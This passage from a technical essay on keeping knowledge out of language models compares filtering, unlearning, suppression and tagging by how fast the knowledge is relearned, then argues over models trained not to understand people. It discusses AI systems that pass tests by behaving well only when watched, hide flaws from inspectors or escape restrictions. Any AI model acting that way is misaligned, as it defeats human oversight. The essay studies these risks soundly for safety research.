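| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | 13 million tokens | 85 million (weak filter) or 92 million (strict filter) | Selective Gradient Masking 92 million |
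| Rathi and Radford: medicine, 1.8 billion weights | 1 (reference) | 1.5 times as many tokens | Loss masking 3 times, token deletion 13 times |
| O'Brien and colleagues: proxy biology, 6.9 billion weights | Less than a tenth as resistant | Still resistant after about 300 million tokens | – |
| Roland and colleagues: children's stories, 26 million weights | Compute ratio 0.98 | Compute ratio 0.87 | GRAM 0.86 |

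The first three rows use RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to turn its internal representations of the forget text into noise while preserving its representations of other text. The last row gives the compute ratio on excluded topics after a small, fixed amount of fine-tuning, so a lower number means the model recovered less knowledge.

Filtering made models more resistant to relearning than unlearning did in every row except the first. The first row differs because *DETER* applied RMU to an already filtered model. Its results show that RMU added a little resistance beyond what filtering provided, but not how RMU would perform in place of filtering.

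Shilov and colleagues come closest to measuring the effort of learning a subject from nothing. Their Wikipedia corpus contained about 137 million tokens on biology. The filtered models needed 62% to 67% of that amount to catch up, while the unlearned model needed about 10%. Under Google DeepMind's ideal of complete removal, the figure would be near 100%.

### What suppression adds

After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the program in *DETER* takes one suppression step, which raises the loss on some of the removed medical documents. In its simplest form, this reverses the sign in the usual update:

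new weight = old weight + step size × gradient

The extra steps add about 2% to the computation. Relearning took three times as much training after suppression as after filtering in the smallest model, and 20 times as much in the largest. The side effects were moderate. In the largest model, the loss on biology answers was 0.59 higher than in the unfiltered model, a larger increase than with filtering alone but smaller than with token deletion.

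Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, and the suppressed model needed only about 50 fine-tuning steps. After 16 million tokens, its loss on medical answers matched the token-deletion model's, though it was still higher than the filtered model's. The 20-fold advantage therefore describes how much fine-tuning it takes to reach one particular loss, and doesn't mean that medical ability stays 20 times harder to restore.

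### Why the numbers don't transfer

The two tests in the table set very different targets, so their results don't show that filtering Wikipedia is 850 times as effective as filtering the educational web pages in *DETER*. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of biology article that the researchers used for testing, so the filtered models had a lot to catch up on. *DETER* trained its models on web pages but tested them on medical research papers. Before fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's loss on these papers was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's.

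A few steps of fine-tuning could have closed that gap by teaching the model how medical papers are written, without restoring its ability to answer medical questions. The results on medical questions support this explanation. In the model with 521 million weights, filtering raised the loss on correct medical answers by 1.37. After fine-tuning brought the filtered model's loss on papers level with the unfiltered model's, its loss on answers was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's.

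The result also depends on how many tokens each training step uses. Each fine-tuning step in the Wikipedia experiment used about 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice the total that the filtered model in *DETER* needed. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the result. In *DETER*, the smallest filtered model needed 130,000 tokens with one optimiser used throughout and 270,000 with another.

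Ratios within a paper avoid some of these problems, but they don't transfer reliably either. Rathi and Radford found that token deletion required nearly nine times as much relearning as document filtering. In *DETER*, the ratio was about two. Both experiments removed medical text from the same collection of web pages, but they used different classifiers, thresholds, optimisers and model sizes. Nobody has tested which of these explains the difference.

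Relearning appears to fall much faster with model size when it is measured as a share of pretraining than when it is measured in tokens. In *DETER*, the smallest filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens to relearn and the largest needed 0.10 million, but the largest was pretrained on about nine times as much text. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover, and that this share fell most steeply for the unlearned models.

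Roland and colleagues instead fixed the amount of fine-tuning data in their scaling experiment, giving each model, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, about half a million tokens from each excluded subject. Larger filtered models recovered less of what the unfiltered model knew, but their fine-tuning sample was also much smaller relative to their pretraining data. The test shows how much someone with a small fixed dataset could restore, but not how quickly a user with more resources could do it.

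O'Brien and colleagues also limited the amount of training, though their limit was far higher. They trained for two passes through a set of proxy papers, up to 10,000 steps. That figure is the limit of their test, not the amount of training needed to match the unfiltered model. They point out that someone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could probably run thousands, so obtaining suitable text may be the bigger obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000.

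Finally, a model may relearn slowly because it is weak at everything. Roland and colleagues found that DEMix, which has a separate module for each category, recovered less excluded knowledge than any other method, with a compute ratio of 0.30. But its ratio on general stories was 0.25, so it had barely learned to write stories. Shilov and colleagues checked for a similar effect by fine-tuning less-trained filtered models that had the same general loss as their gradient-masked model. In the later stages, the masked model recovered at about the same rate as the equivalent model trained with the weak filter. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore have come from its slightly lower general ability.

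### Comparing tagged and filtered models directly

Searches of the literature have found no direct comparison of latent knowledge in matched tagged and filtered models, though one may exist. The closest experiments measured something else. Korbak and colleagues trained both kinds of model but measured their output and general ability. Maini and colleagues compared tagged models with models trained only on safe text, but tested whether they complied with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues later fine-tuned the unfiltered and filtered models from that project, but not a tagged one. The other relearning experiments in the table didn't include tagged models either.

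A small experiment could fill much of this gap without using hazardous material. A developer could invent 2,000 ferries and assign each ferry one of ten departure times. Half the ferries would appear only on flagged pages, and the other half only on ordinary pages. Each ferry would need perhaps a hundred differently worded passages giving its departure time, so that even a small model could learn it. Because the ferries don't exist, the filtered model couldn't learn their times from a page the classifier missed.

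The developer would train the three models from several random starting points and ask for the departure times under each tag. There are three plausible outcomes for the tagged model:

| Test on facts from flagged pages | The tag doesn't confine the facts | The tag confines the facts | The model never learned the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tag | Mostly correct | Near 10% | Near 10% |
| Bad tag | Mostly correct | Mostly correct | Near 10% |
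| No tag, after further training on unrelated untagged text | Mostly correct | Likely to improve | Near 10% |
| After training on half the facts, score on the other half | Mostly correct | Likely to improve | Near 10% |

The filtered model should match the last column throughout. If the tagged model matched it too, tagging would have prevented learning, even though the training objective rewards it. The experiments with documents labelled as false make the tagged model more likely to match the first column for simple facts, but those with artificial languages show that it could match the second. The control ferries would show whether a low score came from the tag's effect on question answering in general.

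The same setup could test what happens when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it misses ten of the hundred passages about each flagged ferry. The filtered model trains on only those ten, while the tagged model trains on all hundred, including ten with the good tag. If facts learned under one tag are readily available under the other, the tagged model should give the right departure time more often than the filtered one, even when prompted with the good tag.

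Departure times are isolated facts, and a tag might affect general skills differently. To test this, the developer could have the flagged pages list fares that follow a formula no page states, then ask each model to price journeys that appear nowhere in the corpus. A tagged model that prices them correctly under the good tag would be applying a general rule it had inferred from the flagged text.

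## Choosing a method for a model meant not to understand people

A model meant not to understand people is the hardest case for every method, because the developer has to keep it from learning the general skill of predicting what people think and do.

### Reasons to want one

Kumar and Garrabrant first consider how people can check an AI system's work. Suppose a powerful system designs a transport network for a new city, and people inspect the plan before anyone builds it. If the system knows nothing about people, a plan that looks good to them probably is good, because the system could not have aimed for their approval. But a system that has learned how people judge plans may have found a bad plan that looks good to them. They compare this to an exam, where a high score is weaker evidence that a student knows the subject if the student prepared by studying past papers.

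Keeping a model ignorant of people doesn't completely remove the problem. If developers reject every system whose plans look flawed, they will eventually be left with one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure because it acts only when developers revise the system, whereas a system that models human judgement can aim for approval in every task.

The essay's other main reason is that software has bugs. If a programmer swaps a plus for a minus in a system's objective, the result is likely to be worse when the objective concerns what people want than when it concerns puzzles. A system that misbehaves for any reason can also hide its misbehaviour better if it can predict what its supervisors will overlook. The essay also raises two worries that are more speculative: a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and predicting goal-directed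 people might produce goal-directed parts inside the system.

A later proposal, called STEM AI, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Supporters argue that this is much easier than telling whether a model is helping someone or manipulating them. Helping and manipulating both draw on knowledge of what the person wants, while reasoning about physics should look different from reasoning about people.

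### Objections

The most obvious drawback is that the model is less useful. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that someone with a superb theorem prover would still have to work out how to use it to improve the world. A model that doesn't understand people can't fill in what a vague request leaves out, so users have to specify each task completely, and people often omit things they care about when they write objectives. A model asked for the fastest transport network might harm passengers because it doesn't know that they don't want to be crushed.

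Even understanding a request may require some knowledge of minds. People routinely say less than they mean, and listeners work out the rest from what the speaker probably believes and wants. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that, in language models too, this kind of interpretation is linked to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. If so, a developer can't expect to remove theory of mind and keep a model that chats normally.

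There are also safety objections:

- A STEM AI can't help with research on making AI safe for people, so it could speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the precautions. (One reply is that it could work on brain scanning and emulation, which might help indirectly.)
- Supervisors who correct a model's reasoning, and not just its results, teach it how people reason. Keeping it human-blind means giving up some of that supervision.
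- A sufficiently capable model with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about people later, and might do so quickly. It might also build another model that lacks its restrictions.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their case as decisive, but they argue that a developer should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done very well or not at all. That counts against any method that leaves a model with a rough, unexamined picture of people.

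### Sorting a corpus

Suppose the developer accepts these costs and wants a model for physics and chemistry. The available corpus has 100 billion tokens of four kinds (the sizes are invented):

| Text | Tokens | What it teaches about people | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and code | 30 billion | A little, through explanations and the choice of problems | Keep most of it, but remove fields such as psychology and economics |
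| Forums | 45 billion | What people want, what they misunderstand and how they persuade each other | Remove |
| Fiction | 15 billion | Motives, lies and mistaken beliefs | Remove |
| Writing about AI | 10 billion | What AI systems are, and how people test and supervise them | Remove if the model should also be ignorant of itself |

Removing the last row has its own price, because the model could no longer help with machine learning research.

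Running a classifier over the whole corpus works badly here because most of the text is unwanted. With the same error rates as in the earlier examples, about 19% of the remaining text would come from the excluded sources. A better method is to build the corpus from sources known to be suitable, such as formal proofs, chemical databases and physics papers. The developer can then use a classifier to find stray text about people in a collection where it is rare.

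This leaves less than a third of the original text. The developer could replace some of the removed text with computer-generated material, such as the output of physical simulations. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human writing and video.

### Why tagging defeats the purpose

Tagging would keep all 100 billion tokens and mark 70 billion of them as human material. Consider one short passage from the fiction:

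> Anna left the ferry tickets in the drawer and went out. Tom moved them to his coat. When Anna came back, she looked for them in the

The next word is "drawer", because Anna doesn't know that the tickets have moved. A model that tracks only objects would give "coat" the highest probability and might give "drawer" 10%, for a loss of 2.30. A model that also tracks what Anna believes might give "drawer" 90%, for a loss of 0.11. Training therefore rewards the model for representing Anna's belief. A "fiction" tag doesn't indicate where Anna will look, so the model still has to learn to work that out, and it does so in weights it also uses for physics.

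Psychologists call this a false-belief task. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked performance on such tasks through the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open family of models, using 50 saved versions of each model size. Larger models generally did better when a character's belief was false, but worse when it was true. Words such as "thinks" also influenced the answers, so the models may have relied partly on verbal cues. Ordinary text prediction was enough to produce this skill, and the developer of a human-blind model wants to keep out even an imperfect version of it.

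A tag is unlikely to confine the model's ability to track people's beliefs to tagged text, because that ability helps it predict forums, fiction, news and much scientific argument. The finished model would still model people well and would also have a setting for technical prose.

### What the other methods leave behind

Filtering removes Anna and Tom from physics text, but what remains still contains information about the people who wrote it. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Textbook exercises tend to have tidy answers because a teacher chose the numbers. An optics chapter may include the remark that "students often forget the minus sign", which is a fact about people, and code comments contain apologies and jokes. Deleting such remarks token by token would help, but no classifier can remove the information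 carried by the choice of which problems were worth solving. How much a large model could infer from these traces is unknown, though it should be far less than it would learn from a novel.

Loss masking is a poor way to keep the technical parts of forums. Suppose someone writes, "I pushed the wall for an hour and I'm exhausted, so how can the work be zero?" and the reply explains that in physics, work requires movement. If the developer masks the question and trains on the reply, the model isn't trained to write like a confused student. But it can predict the reply better by recognising the student's misunderstanding, so it is still trained to diagnose confusion. A safer option is to rewrite the reply as a plain statement of the definition of work and discard the rest.

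Gradient routing would send the 70 billion human tokens to weights that the developer later deletes. Little of the text was flagged in the Wikipedia experiment, but here most of the training would go into those weights. Until the developer deletes them, the complete network is the model the developer wanted to avoid. Routing could still be worthwhile for catching human passages that nobody labelled, or if the developer also wants the complete model for another purpose and can guard it. Otherwise, it takes more compute than training on the technical text alone and gives less assurance that the model doesn't understand people.

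The best choice for this corpus is therefore to select whole sources, delete or rewrite the human remarks inside them, and use no tags for human material.

The same restriction has to continue after pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces what several small open models say about themselves mainly to the later stages of training. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used for fine-tuning. That fine-tuning made first-person talk as an AI the default, although it used only about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. A developer who filtered the corpus and then applied standard instruction tuning would teach the model that it is an assistant talking to a person. A human-blind model would instead need training on formally stated problems, with automatic checks of its answers.

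### A filter for text about AI

Nobody appears to have built a general language model that doesn't understand people. The closest practical case concerns the last row of the corpus table. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters to test whether text about badly behaved AI makes a model trained on it behave badly.

Their filter flagged any document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer". A more general word such as "robot" counted only if the document also contained a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". The researchers designed the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a final phase, and they replaced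 those documents with others from the retained text. They consider the filter too crude for commercial use. It would presumably remove pages about electrical transformers, which a science model needs.

To measure behaviour, they asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations, such as whether to make its successor loyal to itself. One set of questions came from articles and another from a textbook. They also trained a model on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well. The table gives the share of bad choices before and after post-training (instruction tuning and preference training):

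| Training data | Articles: before | Articles: after | Textbook: before | Textbook: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

Filtering clearly changed the models' choices before post-training. After post-training, the gap on the article questions fell from 14 points to 4, though it was still about 10 when the prompt called the model an AI assistant. Filtering barely changed general ability, as the filtered model scored 0.48 on average and the unfiltered one 0.49. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so small differences may be due to chance.

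These figures don't measure self-knowledge. In the tests before post-training, every prompt began by stating that the model was an AI, and many questions also described its situation, so a model that didn't know what it was could still have picked the nicer option. A direct test would withhold that information. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one in which the prompt instructs the model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. Even that test would reveal little about a model that has just been through standard fine-tuning, which may have taught it the answer.

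Another result does suggest ignorance. On a personality test given before post-training, the filtered model chose more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of how an "AI system" should behave, which moved its answers closer to random guessing. On the other questions, guessing would give 50% bad choices, and the filtered model moved away from that figure, so guessing can't explain its improvement there. Perhaps the model relied on a general sense of decent conduct learned from the remaining text about people. A human-blind model would have no similar sense to rely on.

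In the last row of the table, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, which is an argument against filtering for a developer who cares only about behaviour. That result may not hold for more capable systems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then training it to reason. Good and bad examples still shifted its answers to the multiple-choice questions, though by less. They made no consistent difference in more realistic conversations or in tasks where the model acted on its own. OpenAI tested only added documents, so we don't know whether the effects of filtering would fade in the same way.

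### When tagging would be enough

The case for tagging is that a model harms people through what it does, so knowledge it never misuses is harmless. A ferry company's booking assistant, for example, has to understand that a customer is nervous in order to reassure him, so making it human-blind would leave it unfit for the job. If it reliably avoids pressuring him, its knowledge of how to pressure people does no harm and may help it warn him about a ticket scam.

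This argument holds when the danger is that the model will imitate manipulative text by default. It also requires the company to keep the weights, set the tags itself and test the prompts customers are likely to type. Most commercial products are closer to this situation than to the one that worries Kumar and Garrabrant.

Tagging fails if an attacker obtains the weights, as it does for any tagged knowledge. It also fails if the model might pursue aims of its own, because a model that understands its testers could pass every behavioural test by behaving well only when it is tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model with situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances, can behave differently when it is being evaluated. Leading models are starting to show such awareness reliably in tests, and research on whether developers can prevent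 it is at an early stage.

Tagging also doesn't help with the problem of the transport plan. A classifier, or the people who trained it, assigns the good token based on what they can detect in the text, so a persuasive plan with a hidden flaw would get the good token too.
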